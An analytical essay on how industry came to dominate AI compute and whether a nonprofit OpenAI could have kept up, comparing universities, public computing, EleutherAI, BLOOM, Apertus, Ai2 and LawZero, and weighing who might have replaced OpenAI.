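Industry had come to dominate computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers in AI, according to MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, which summarises a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. In 2004, 21 percent of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry, and by 2020 almost 70 percent did. Companies built 11 percent of the largest models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. In 2021 the American government's non-defence agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI, the same amount Google's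 parent company had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) had already found that companies' share of deep-learning papers was rising, and faster after 2012, mainly because of the biggest technology firms.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) studied 650 notable models. Among those in the top quarter for compute when they appeared, academic labs built about 65 percent in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, universities working alone built one. In 2,333 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware that was, on average, about five times as powerful as other teams' hardware. The gap was much wider among the largest models. The largest language-type model from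 an academically led team, a model of proteins trained on a government supercomputer, used less than 1 percent of the compute of industry's largest model.

Since then universities have almost disappeared from these counts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable models from 2025, including 87 built by companies, five by companies and universities together, and one by universities alone. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) counts none from universities alone in 2024. All these counts use data from Epoch AI or its founders, so they don't independently confirm one another. Epoch also chooses the notable models by hand and may miss good small ones, but it would have to miss a great many for that to explain the gap between companies' 87 models and universities' one.

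### What an academic can use

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academics at 35 institutions about the computing they could use for one experiment. The typical answer was four GPUs for a few days. Better-resourced respondents could use four for weeks, or eight to 16 for days. Some waited two or three days for their turn on a shared machine, and 85 percent had no budget to rent computing from a cloud company. Forty-one percent said their institution's cluster couldn't link several machines for one job, an ability that Sutskever thought had changed the field.

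Fifty volunteers, most of them PhD students, are a small sample, but larger studies found similar numbers. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) found that 62 percent of 229 language researchers had fewer than eight GPUs. That survey included people in industry, and 15 respondents had about 86 percent of the GPUs reported. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on large general-purpose models at eight top conferences from 2022 to 2024. The median paper used four GPUs. However, only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used, and authors who answered a survey had often used more than they had reported.

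Khandelwal and colleagues measured what academics could train on such hardware. With well-chosen software settings, four of Nvidia's A100 chips could reproduce a model with 1 billion parameters in 18 days. A model with 6.9 billion would take 170 days. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, so in 2024 a fairly lucky academic could train a model about as large as OpenAI's best model in early 2019. Better data and methods would make it more capable than GPT-2, but it would still be about five years behind in size.

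### Where academic ideas still matter

Academics wrote 68 percent of the AI papers published in 2024, and companies wrote 11 percent, according to Stanford HAI. Academics also wrote most of the 100 most-cited papers. The number from industry fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, although this count seems to exclude joint work, since Google alone contributed to seven. Companies have become more secretive, and researchers can't cite unpublished methods, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that companies had fewer good ideas.

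When a leading developer adopts an academic method, that is better evidence of influence. The GPT models process text in fragments of words, chosen by a technique called byte pair encoding. Rico Sennrich and two colleagues at the University of Edinburgh adapted it from data compression for machine translation in 2015, and OpenAI has used versions of it since the first GPT.

FlashAttention is a more recent case. A language model compares every word fragment in a passage with every other one, and GPUs used to write this huge table of comparisons to main memory and read it back. In 2022 Tri Dao, then a PhD student at Stanford, and his colleagues found a way to do the calculation in small blocks that fit in the chip's much faster inner memory. The result is the same, but the chip spends far less time moving data. The main tests used only eight GPUs. The next year the developers of PyTorch, the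 software most AI labs use for training, built FlashAttention into it.

Another Stanford group simplified the way developers train models on human preferences. Developers usually trained a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning, often PPO, to train the first model to produce answers that the second model rated highly. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and his colleagues showed that the second model was unnecessary. Their method, direct preference optimization, raises the probability of the answer people preferred relative to the one they rejected, and limits how far the model drifts from where it started. They tested it on models of up to about 6 billion parameters that others had trained. Meta used it the following year for Llama 3, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters.

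These are selected examples, so they can't show how much of the progress at leading labs came from universities. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing it took to develop a broader set of 36 training improvements, each used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. Half could have been developed with eight or fewer Nvidia H100 chips, which is more than most academics have but within reach of a well-funded group. The paper doesn't sort the improvements by who invented them. It also finds that the compute needed for the more demanding improvements was doubling every year, so the share open to small labs is probably shrinking.

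Universities seem to do best where a small test predicts what will happen in a large model. FlashAttention, for example, saves time on one GPU for the same reason that it does on thousands. But smaller models were bad at picking up new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, so someone had to pay for a large training run to find out that GPT-3 could do it.

Academics also depend on models that companies give away. Only 13 percent of the papers that Hao and colleagues examined dealt with the initial training of a model, and academics and others used Meta's Llama more than any other model. Besiroglu and colleagues found earlier that the number of NeurIPS papers studying Google's BERT more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. This dependence gives companies some power over what universities study, and a company can stop releasing models at any time.

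It is less clear how much a shortage of compute reduces an academic's influence. Hao and colleagues found that papers from institutions with more computing power tended to be cited more, but such institutions also have famous names and well-connected staff, which could also attract citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), which covers papers at leading language processing conferences, casts doubt on a simple link.

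### Public computing

Academics have kept some influence on policy. One result is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), an American programme that gives researchers access to computing, data and models. Two Stanford professors, Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, campaigned for a national research cloud in 2020, and Congress soon ordered a plan for one. In January 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years.

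A pilot began a year later and supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version, though that money is not mainly for chips. The task force's full plan would have cost about $430 million a year, less than 1 percent of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026.

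Some European countries have bought large computers for their researchers. The table compares two of these computers with the chips a typical academic had and with Epoch AI's estimate of those used to train GPT-4.5. The chips differ, and the academic's four are usually older and slower than the rest.

| User | Chips |
|---|---|
| Typical academic, 2024 | 4, for days at a time |
| Isambard-AI, University of Bristol, 2025 | 5,448 |
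| Swiss universities' shared cluster | about 10,000 |
| OpenAI, for GPT-4.5 | 40,000 to 100,000, for three to five months |

On these figures, the Swiss cluster would need between one year and a little over four years to train GPT-4.5, if no one else used it. A single laboratory with the whole cluster could still train models that no university group can attempt alone. But governments buy these machines for many groups to share. If the task force's $430 million a year were split evenly among the pilot's 900 teams, each would get about $480,000.

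Sharing doesn't even spread the computing very widely. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive American universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on national systems from 2014 to 2023. Besiroglu and colleagues wanted public computing to go to work that companies neglect, such as safety research and models for tropical diseases. That is a sensible aim, but it was never meant to put a university at the frontier. Public money can build large models if a government gives enough of it to one place. Besiroglu and colleagues also noted that Chinese government-sponsored labs, with a level of public funding and compute unmatched elsewhere, had built a good share of the large models from outside industry.

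### Was OpenAI like a university?

In 2018 OpenAI spent $51.5 million, nearly all of it on research. Allen and Taufer cite a survey of 57 American computing departments in which a department at the 90th percentile spent $45.5 million on research in the latest year. So OpenAI was spending more seven years earlier, even without adjusting for inflation, than almost any of these departments. OpenAI's leaders could also spend their money wherever they wanted, while a department's money belongs to dozens of professors who won it for their own projects and can't pool it to train one model.

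They could also assign engineers to keep large training runs going through constant hardware failures. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that universities rarely employ such engineers, since individual students or small teams do most PhD research. Projects in Hao and colleagues' survey had a median of four contributors and typically lasted four months, while the GPT-3 paper had 31 authors.

Academic careers also reward novelty. GPT-3 was largely GPT-2 made more than 100 times bigger, and a student who spent three years on that might have struggled to convince examiners that it was new. OpenAI had no examiners, and its leaders believed in scale. But until 2019 it divided its staff and machines among video games, robots and language, so it shared some of a university's lack of focus.

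These differences would have let OpenAI keep up with the frontier for longer. With $100 million a year, it might have spent $20 million on its largest run, more than 200 times the roughly $85,000 cost of the four-chip machine that Khandelwal and colleagues describe. If the cost of frontier training grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, a budget that much larger lasts about six years longer. Extrapolating at that rate from GPT-3's $4.4 million puts frontier runs past $85,000 around the end of 2015 and past $20 million in early 2022. This estimate is crude, because the cost of the largest runs varied a lot between fields, but it roughly fits the fact that industry teams have trained most of the largest models since 2017.

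The universities' experience is therefore a reasonable guide, with a delay of several years, to OpenAI's chances of building the largest models, but a poor one to whether other developers would have used its ideas. Even with four GPUs each, academics kept producing methods that the leading companies wanted. A nonprofit OpenAI would have had hundreds of times as much computing power for its main project, as well as the team behind PPO and GPT.

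OpenAI would have been worse off than a university in one respect. A professor who falls behind Google still has tenure, students and a salary that tuition helps pay. OpenAI had asked its donors for money to compete with Google, and some of them might have stopped giving once they saw that it couldn't.

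## How close have nonprofit and public model builders come?

Since 2020 a few nonprofits and publicly funded groups have trained large language models from scratch. They resemble a donation-funded OpenAI more closely than a university department does, because they devoted a team and a large share of their computers to one model. Most are "fully open", meaning they publish the training data, code and intermediate versions as well as the finished model.

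### EleutherAI and BLOOM

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an online group of volunteers who wanted to build a public equivalent of GPT-3. It had no payroll and borrowed its chips, first from Google and later from CoreWeave, a cloud company. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters. The final training run took about two and a half months on 96 Nvidia A100 chips. Renting the chips for that long would have cost roughly $300,000. The run used less than a fifth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3.

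In 2023 EleutherAI became a formal nonprofit with about 20 full-time staff and money from companies such as Stability AI and Hugging Face. By then Meta and others had started to release bigger models, and EleutherAI was moving away from building large models and turning mainly to studying how models work.

BigScience was a much larger effort. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, organised it in 2021 with French research agencies, and more than 1,000 researchers took part. The French state gave computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris. Between March and July 2022, the team used 384 A100 chips to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Training it took about a quarter more compute than training GPT-3.

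BLOOM came out two years after GPT-3 but did worse on English tests. It covered 46 languages, and only about 30 percent of its training text was English. The team had also settled the design before DeepMind showed that models of this size needed far more text, a finding released the month BLOOM's training began. BigScience wound down after the release and never trained a larger successor.

### Apertus

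Switzerland's two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, and released it in September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Training used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips and about 6 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that would have cost about $12 million, but CSCS granted the time. The core team had 17 members. The wider Swiss AI Initiative, which includes Apertus, has about 20 million Swiss francs of public money for 2025 to 2028.

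The run used about 21 times as much compute as GPT-3 and roughly a third as much as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Keeping it going took a lot of engineering. A driver fault slowed some processors unpredictably, an operating system flaw crashed whole machines, and slow storage made the training speed fluctuate. CSCS had engineers who could fix these problems.

The first version of Apertus disappointed many people. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, writes that some users called it "unusable". Federico Magnolfi, who heads language processing at the firm Artificialy, told Swissinfo that Apertus was around two years behind the best American models at launch. Its developers had accepted limits that companies usually avoid. They left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI data collection, including older copies made before the owners objected.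 About 40 percent of the training text was in languages other than English.

CSCS and the universities released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. It handles images and audio, and EPFL says it reasons better. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leads, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

### The Allen Institute for AI

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, is the best match for OpenAI in size and funding. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set it up in 2014, and his fortune has paid for most of it since. It had about 200 staff in March 2026, according to GeekWire. At OpenAI's average pay in 2017, 200 people would cost $58 million a year. Renting the 1,024 H100 chips on which Ai2 trained its latest large model would cost another $18 million. So Ai2 probably spends at least $75 million a year, not far from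 the $100 million that OpenAI could plausibly have raised. This is a rough estimate, and many of Ai2's staff work on other things, such as software for conservation.

Ai2 calls its language models OLMo, or Olmo in recent versions. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) presented models with up to 32 billion parameters that were competitive with open-weight models of similar size from Alibaba, Google and Meta. Olmo 3 followed in late 2025. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the largest version took about 56 days from the start of training to the final evaluation, and would have cost $2.75 million if Ai2 had rented the chips at $2 per chip per hour. After the release, Ai2 ran the last stage of training for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce Olmo 3.1, which adds about $0.2 million at the same rate.

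Those sums leave out exploratory research, which Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates can take up 82 percent of a training effort. If that held for Olmo 3, the whole effort used about $15 million of computing. Ai2 therefore put only a few percent of its probable budget into its biggest run. The earlier estimate of when a nonprofit OpenAI would fall behind assumed that it would spend a fifth of its money on its biggest run, so it would have had to concentrate its spending far more than Ai2 did.

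Olmo 3 also depended on other developers' work. One stage of its training paired answers to the same question from Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and a far smaller Qwen model, and taught Olmo to prefer the larger model's answer. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Olmo came close to Qwen 3 32B after training on only a sixth as many tokens. That is impressive, but Olmo needed fewer tokens partly because it learned from Qwen.

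In 2025 Ai2 won the largest public award of its kind, to build open models that scientists can use. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) promised $75 million over five years, and Nvidia promised $77 million. CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models for U.S. Scientific Innovation* describes Nvidia's share as "technology, resources, and expertise". Together the contributions are worth about $30 million a year, more than seven times what NSF gave each of its first AI institutes in 2020. NSF justified the award by saying that the cost of building powerful models had outgrown the budgets of university labs. Such an award would have been very useful to OpenAI in 2019, but the government made this one only after ChatGPT had shown what these models could do.

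### How large is the gap?

The table uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from law to physics, because developers have run it on both old and new models. Researchers at the data company Bloomberg tested the two oldest open models in 2023, and Ettinger and colleagues tested the two newer ones. The lag is how long each open model came out after an OpenAI model with a similar or higher score.

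| Model and release | Main support | GPU-hours for the final run | MMLU score | Earlier OpenAI model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B, February 2022 | Volunteers and borrowed chips | 0.2 million | 36 | GPT-3, 44 | Over 20 months |
| BLOOM, July 2022 | French state | 1.1 million | 39 | GPT-3, 44 | Over 25 months |
| Apertus 70B, September 2025 | Swiss state | 6 million | 70 | GPT-3.5, 70 | 34 months |
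| Olmo 3.1 32B, December 2025 | Allen's fortune, NSF and Nvidia | 1.5 million | 86 | GPT-4, 86 | 33 months |

Developers present MMLU questions in slightly different ways, which can change a score by several points. The test also puts a small model like Olmo at a disadvantage, because it measures recall of facts, and larger models remember more of them.

Olmo does much better in mathematics. It scored 80.6 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, about the same as OpenAI's o1 a year earlier. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 59.1 percent, according to Design for Online's *AllenAI*, which copies results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached that level 18 months earlier. So Ai2 was one to three years behind the frontier at the end of 2025, depending on the test.

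The lower end of that range probably makes Olmo 3.1 look better than it is. On the same page, Olmo 3.1 scores 13.9 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) put an early-2025 version of DeepSeek V3 at 22, the leading model of that spring at 35, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 60 in April 2026. If all these figures come from the same edition of the index, Olmo was well behind an open-weight model nine months older.

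K2-V2, from the LLM360 project at a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi, is a stronger open model on several tests. Its 70-billion-parameter version scored 88.4 on MMLU, a level OpenAI's GPT-4o had reached 19 months earlier, and beat Olmo 3.1 on science questions. An updated base version from January 2026 had the best mathematics score among the large base models that Ettinger and colleagues compared, ahead of models from Alibaba, Google and Meta. Because that comparison came from Ai2, a competitor with no reason to favor K2-V2, it is good evidence that public money can buy a strong model of moderate size.

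Compute alone doesn't explain the differences. Apertus used about six times as much compute as Olmo 3 but scored 0.1 percent on the 2025 AIME, while Olmo 3 scored 78.1 percent. Olmo 3 had gone through a long stage of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list that method among their plans for later versions of Apertus. A lab trying to catch up can gain more from knowing current training methods than from having several times as much compute.

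But the gap in compute has become much wider, even though the largest publicly funded training runs grew 17-fold in three years. BLOOM used about a sixth as much compute as Google's PaLM, the largest known model when BLOOM appeared. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is about 70 times the amount used for Apertus, which came out two months later.

### Why Ai2's leaders left

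On 12 March 2026 Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Bill Hilf, the board chair, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to ask whether trying to keep pace was the best use of charitable money.

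Later that month Microsoft hired Farhadi, along with Ai2's former chief operating officer and two senior researchers, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. Hajishirzi had co-led the OLMo project, and Krishna had led Ai2's work on models that handle images. Their new team at Microsoft had access to billions of dollars' worth of computing. They may also have earned more, but Ai2 and Farhadi's public explanations were about the work.

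Ai2's main donor, the Fund for Science and Technology, had also begun to replace general yearly funding with grants for particular proposals, people with knowledge of the matter told GeekWire. They expected the fund, a $3.1 billion foundation created under Allen's instructions, to favour real-world uses of AI over building open models. A spokesperson for the fund said that Ai2's work and mission "remain the same" and that the fund's own strategy was still in development. The fund could hardly have paid to develop frontier models anyway. If it spends 5 percent of its assets a year, it has about $155 million for AI, biology and the environment together.

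Peter Clark, who took over as interim chief executive, has kept open models among the institute's priorities, alongside tools for scientists, robotics and environmental work. In May 2026 he said on Ai2's website that its projects show a developer can be open and still operate at the frontier, but Olmo's scores on general tests don't support that. Ai2's newest language models are small. In late November it published Olmicro, a set of models with at most 2.7 billion parameters, and on 1 December a research assistant with 4 billion parameters, according to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*. A large model may still be on the way, since the computers from the NSF award began running only in May.

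Companies still give Ai2 money for applied projects. In November Google gave it about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a Google weather model into a free tool for projecting climate change (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). This kind of funding wouldn't help a nonprofit trying to build AGI.

### What they published, and who used it

Artificial Analysis also publishes an *Openness Index*, which scores models from 0 to 100 on how much their developers disclose. Olmo 3 and Apertus get 89, and OpenAI's o3 gets 6. A few other companies come closer to 89. Nvidia, which sells chips to model developers, has published much of the data for its Nemotron family, and one of those models scores 67.

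Published training data lets researchers test explanations they could otherwise only guess at. Yuan He, then at Oxford, and his colleagues studied why a model may recognise a fact in one wording but miss it when the two names swap places. They counted how often names appeared in OLMo's training text and found that the model recognised a fact better when a common name came first and a rare one second than when the order was reversed. Nobody outside OpenAI could do this with GPT-4, because OpenAI has not released its training text.

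Open data also helps researchers find mistakes in their own field. In 2025 several groups found that rewarding a Qwen model at random improved its mathematics almost as much as rewarding correct answers. One suspected cause was that Qwen had already seen the test questions in training, but Alibaba hadn't published the data, so no one could check directly. Ai2 released a version of Olmo 3 for such experiments, after removing the test questions from the training data as far as it could.

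EleutherAI's Pythia, from 2023, is a set of 16 small models. EleutherAI trained them all on data in the same order and saved 154 intermediate versions of each, so researchers can study how an ability develops during training. Ai2 called such suites "very useful for researchers" when it released Olmicro as a more modern equivalent. Praise from another developer is better evidence of usefulness than Ai2's list of discoveries made with its own models.

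Companies have used these resources too. In 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia trained a 530-billion-parameter model mostly on text from the Pile, a collection that EleutherAI's volunteers had published less than a year before. Meta later used part of it to train the first Llama. The Pile contained nearly 200,000 books copied without permission, which drew complaints from publishers and authors. Such legal risk is one reason companies keep their training data secret, and a well-known charity would have faced it too.

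Downloads are weaker evidence. Ai2 reported more than 50 million downloads of its models and datasets since spring 2024, according to AI Engineer's *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai*. Apertus passed four million in its first year. Automated systems can download the same file repeatedly, so download counts are a poor measure of how many people use the models. But Apertus has some real users. Petersen reports in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* that Current AI, a partnership that funds AI in the public interest, chose Apertus in August 2026 as the basis of a chatbot it had built in seven weeks.

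### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern deep learning, started LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to work on safety without competing to build larger models. *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025) reports that it began with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy. Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months, or about $20 million a year, which is less than half of what OpenAI spent in 2018.

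LawZero wants to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. It could check other companies' AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high. Bengio told Axios that the training principle is completely different from that of current systems but can use many of the field's recent advances (*AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety*, 2025). LawZero could therefore start from existing methods and test its idea on a small scale.

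Bengio chose a nonprofit to protect the research from commercial and political pressure. The Decoder reported that he doubted companies such as OpenAI would stay true to their original missions. He told Fortune that by January 2026 he was much more hopeful that a technical solution existed, though he was assessing a project he had founded.

Bengio's plan only postpones the problem of scale. At LawZero's launch, he told The Guardian that a system guarding an AI agent must be at least as smart as the agent. He hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade donors, governments or companies to pay for a version as large as the frontier models. If they refuse, LawZero could show that its method works and still be unable to build a working guard for the systems that worry him most. It would then depend on AI companies adopting the method themselves.

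### Would OpenAI have done better?

OpenAI could almost certainly have stayed a nonprofit research lab for a few more years. When it stopped relying on donations, it already had GPT-2, the people who had built it and a plausible plan for GPT-3. EleutherAI approached GPT-3's performance with borrowed chips and no salaries. None of the other groups had OpenAI's early lead, and most started when training a competitive model already cost many millions of dollars. Some also had other priorities that lowered their scores, such as covering 1,800 languages. How far they lagged is therefore poor evidence of what OpenAI could have done in 2020 or 2021.

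These examples may overstate what a nonprofit OpenAI could have done in later years. The groups used free or discounted chips, software written by Nvidia and Meta, and, in Olmo's case, answers from a company's model. Much of that help exists because companies were competing with one another, so there might have been less of it without OpenAI's investors.

Ai2 is the most informative case because it had a steady donor, an excellent team and roughly as much money as OpenAI could have expected as a nonprofit. Given Ai2's results, the earlier guess that OpenAI might have been about a year behind in 2025 looks optimistic. One to three years seems more likely, unless OpenAI had put much more of its budget into a single model than Ai2 did. A donor can also lose interest in an expensive race while the laboratory is still doing good work. OpenAI's donors might have been more patient than the Allen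 fund, because they had given money specifically for AGI.

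## Who would have taken OpenAI's place?

OpenAI led in language models from 2020 to 2022, and how far other labs lagged behind depended on how fast it moved. If it had stayed a nonprofit and run short of compute, someone else would have had to build what it built next, or it would have come later. Google was the most likely to step in, but Musk and OpenAI's own staff might have done so too.

### Google's unreleased chatbots

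Altman testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Google researchers then introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper that has been cited more than 80,000 times, as Advisor Perspectives' *AI Superstars That Google Lost* (2023) reports.

Google also had a capable chatbot years before ChatGPT. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer, began it in the working time that Google let employees spend on their own ideas. He got few staff, so he recruited helpers "who were ignoring their day jobs", his colleague Noam Shazeer told Business Insider (2023). Google described the chatbot, Meena, in a paper in January 2020. Training it took about a third as much compute as training GPT-3, according to figures in Ben Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022). So Google could do training runs of roughly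 that size four months before OpenAI published GPT-3.

Meena's team wanted to release the chatbot in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because it didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Shazeer joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA and trained it with more data and computing power. Google considered releasing a version in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google later fired, said the company dropped the plan after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused an internal dispute. De Freitas and Shazeer had already left to start Character, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT's release.

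Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* calls LaMDA, Google's chatbot, equal to ChatGPT and perhaps better. Its main source is Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, who worked on the project only until 2020, so his account is weak evidence of how good it was in 2022. He is more reliable on why Google held it back, which he blamed on fear of bad publicity and the memory of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into supporting Hitler. Google also had a search-advertising business to protect, which brought in most of its parent company's $283 billion revenue in 2022. Google could probably have built something like ChatGPT, but it had strong reasons not to be the first to release one.

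### Tesla and xAI

When talks about a for-profit company broke down, Musk proposed moving the lab into Tesla with a $1 billion budget that would grow exponentially, according to an account OpenAI gave while fighting him in court. Shivon Zilis testified that a seat for Altman on Tesla's board was "on the table" in late 2017 (Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026)). Altman testified that Musk repeatedly tried to have Tesla absorb OpenAI, and that this would not have fitted the mission (Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026)). OpenAI's staff didn't want to work at Tesla either.

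It's hard to see how Tesla would have paid for the research. It lost almost $2 billion in 2017 and about $1 billion in 2018. Karpathy, who ran its AI work, hoped that OpenAI's researchers would help Tesla finish a full self-driving system in two or three years, and that extra car sales would then pay for AI research. Tesla had no such system by 2021. In his farewell to OpenAI's staff in February 2018, Musk said he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, but the company concentrated on driving and robots and never produced a leading language model.

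Musk started xAI in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out. By July 2025 it had released Grok 4, one of the largest models anyone had trained, so a rich founder could still catch up after starting very late. But he launched xAI as a competitor to OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and ChatGPT had by then made investors eager to fund one. If OpenAI had remained a small charity, he would have had neither the rival nor the eager investors. He would still have feared DeepMind, but that fear had not led him to found his own lab in the five years after he left OpenAI's board.

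### OpenAI's own staff

In August 2017, Zilis sent Musk a list of the points on which Brockman and Sutskever disagreed with his terms for a new company. Musk replied, "Please encourage them to go start a company. I've had enough." The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Brockman and Sutskever stayed, but they might have left to start their own company if the board had refused to create one in 2019.

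Founders who left OpenAI to start a company would have had a good chance of finding investors. In 2018 possible backers had already shown more interest in investing than in donating, and Reid Hoffman and Khosla Ventures led OpenAI's first investment round in 2019. The charity would have kept its code and name, but the transformer, PPO and the first GPT were public, and the founders would have taken their knowledge with them. Their company would have been the closest substitute for the real OpenAI. It could have followed much the same path, but with no charity in control and no limit on investors' returns.

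Anthropic is evidence that a breakaway can work. A group of OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, founded it in 2021 and built it into one of OpenAI's main rivals. David Manheim, who writes about risks from AI, argues in *How OpenAI - and Sam Altman - Fumbled the Biggest Tech Lead in History* that they left because they cared more about safety than about speed or commercialization. If he's right, a nonprofit OpenAI might have kept them, and Anthropic might not exist. But they took investors' money rather than founding another charity, so even people who disliked OpenAI's commercial turn evidently thought they needed it. If OpenAI had told Amodei in 2021 that it couldn't afford a successor to GPT-3, he might have left for that reason instead.

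### Karpathy's argument against open research

Most of these substitutes would have built on work that OpenAI had published. When Karpathy warned Musk about open research in his email of 31 January 2018, he reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Progress in AI comes mainly from computing power, data and infrastructure. The core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s.
2. OpenAI's funding could not reach the scale needed to compete with Google, which could pay for DeepMind out of a small part of its profits.
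3. Google could copy any published advance almost immediately and use it at a scale OpenAI couldn't match.
4. OpenAI's open research might therefore be "making things worse" by helping Google at no charge.

Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever the next day. He called Karpathy "exactly right" and said that only Tesla could "even hope to hold a candle to Google", though he thought the chance was small.

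If algorithms matter as little as Karpathy argued, Google would gain little by copying them. He partly answered this objection by saying that an algorithm is "inert" until someone runs it at scale, so a small improvement could be worth a lot to a company with enormous computers. But then Google might soon have found the same improvement by itself. Karpathy also assumed that a stronger Google would be a bad outcome. OpenAI's founders agreed, but someone who trusted Google more than OpenAI could accept the first three steps of his argument and welcome the result.

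He was wrong about where the money could come from. He expected a partnership with another large company, such as Apple or Amazon, to fail because of "incompatible company DNA", and he saw no way except through Tesla to raise capital on Google's scale within a decade. OpenAI made its deal with Microsoft the next year. The deal doesn't refute his warning about poor, open laboratories, because OpenAI took investors' money and later became much more secretive.

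### What others copied

Google's BERT, from October 2018, fits Karpathy's prediction well. It came out four months after the first GPT and used the same basic method, but Google trained it to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one. Google built one version the same size as GPT for comparison and another about three times as large.

Others quickly built on GPT-2 even though OpenAI held back the full model. By September 2019 Nvidia had built Megatron, which was based heavily on GPT-2 and had more than five times as many parameters. Graduate students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 with computing power that Google lent them. But OpenAI also benefited from copying others, and nothing Google got from OpenAI before 2020 was as valuable as the transformer, which Google had developed and OpenAI used in GPT-2.

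The most valuable thing others learned from GPT-3 was that a much larger model was worth building. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, also by Cottier, concludes that they had not appreciated how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. Even a laboratory that hides its code can hardly show people a model like GPT-3 without revealing that scale works. If a nonprofit OpenAI had trained GPT-3, published it and then run out of money for a successor, it would have done what Karpathy feared.

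As a nonprofit lab, OpenAI would not have had to publish everything. In November 2015, before OpenAI launched, Altman proposed bylaws under which the board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Sutskever wrote two months later that it was "totally OK to not share the science" as AI came closer, and Musk answered "Yup". In the April 2018 draft of the Charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

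OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper too. Cottier thinks the model was ready about seven months before the paper came out, and that OpenAI could have published four months sooner. An OpenAI employee said the laboratory could delay the paper because of its concerns about AGI, but that it was "really costly if someone releases their paper" first. A nonprofit would have felt the same pressure, since it would have needed results to show its donors. It would also have found recruiting harder if it stopped sharing its research. Still, it could have kept its most dangerous or useful findings private for months, perhaps longer, without losing its nonprofit status.

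### Were these models coming anyway?

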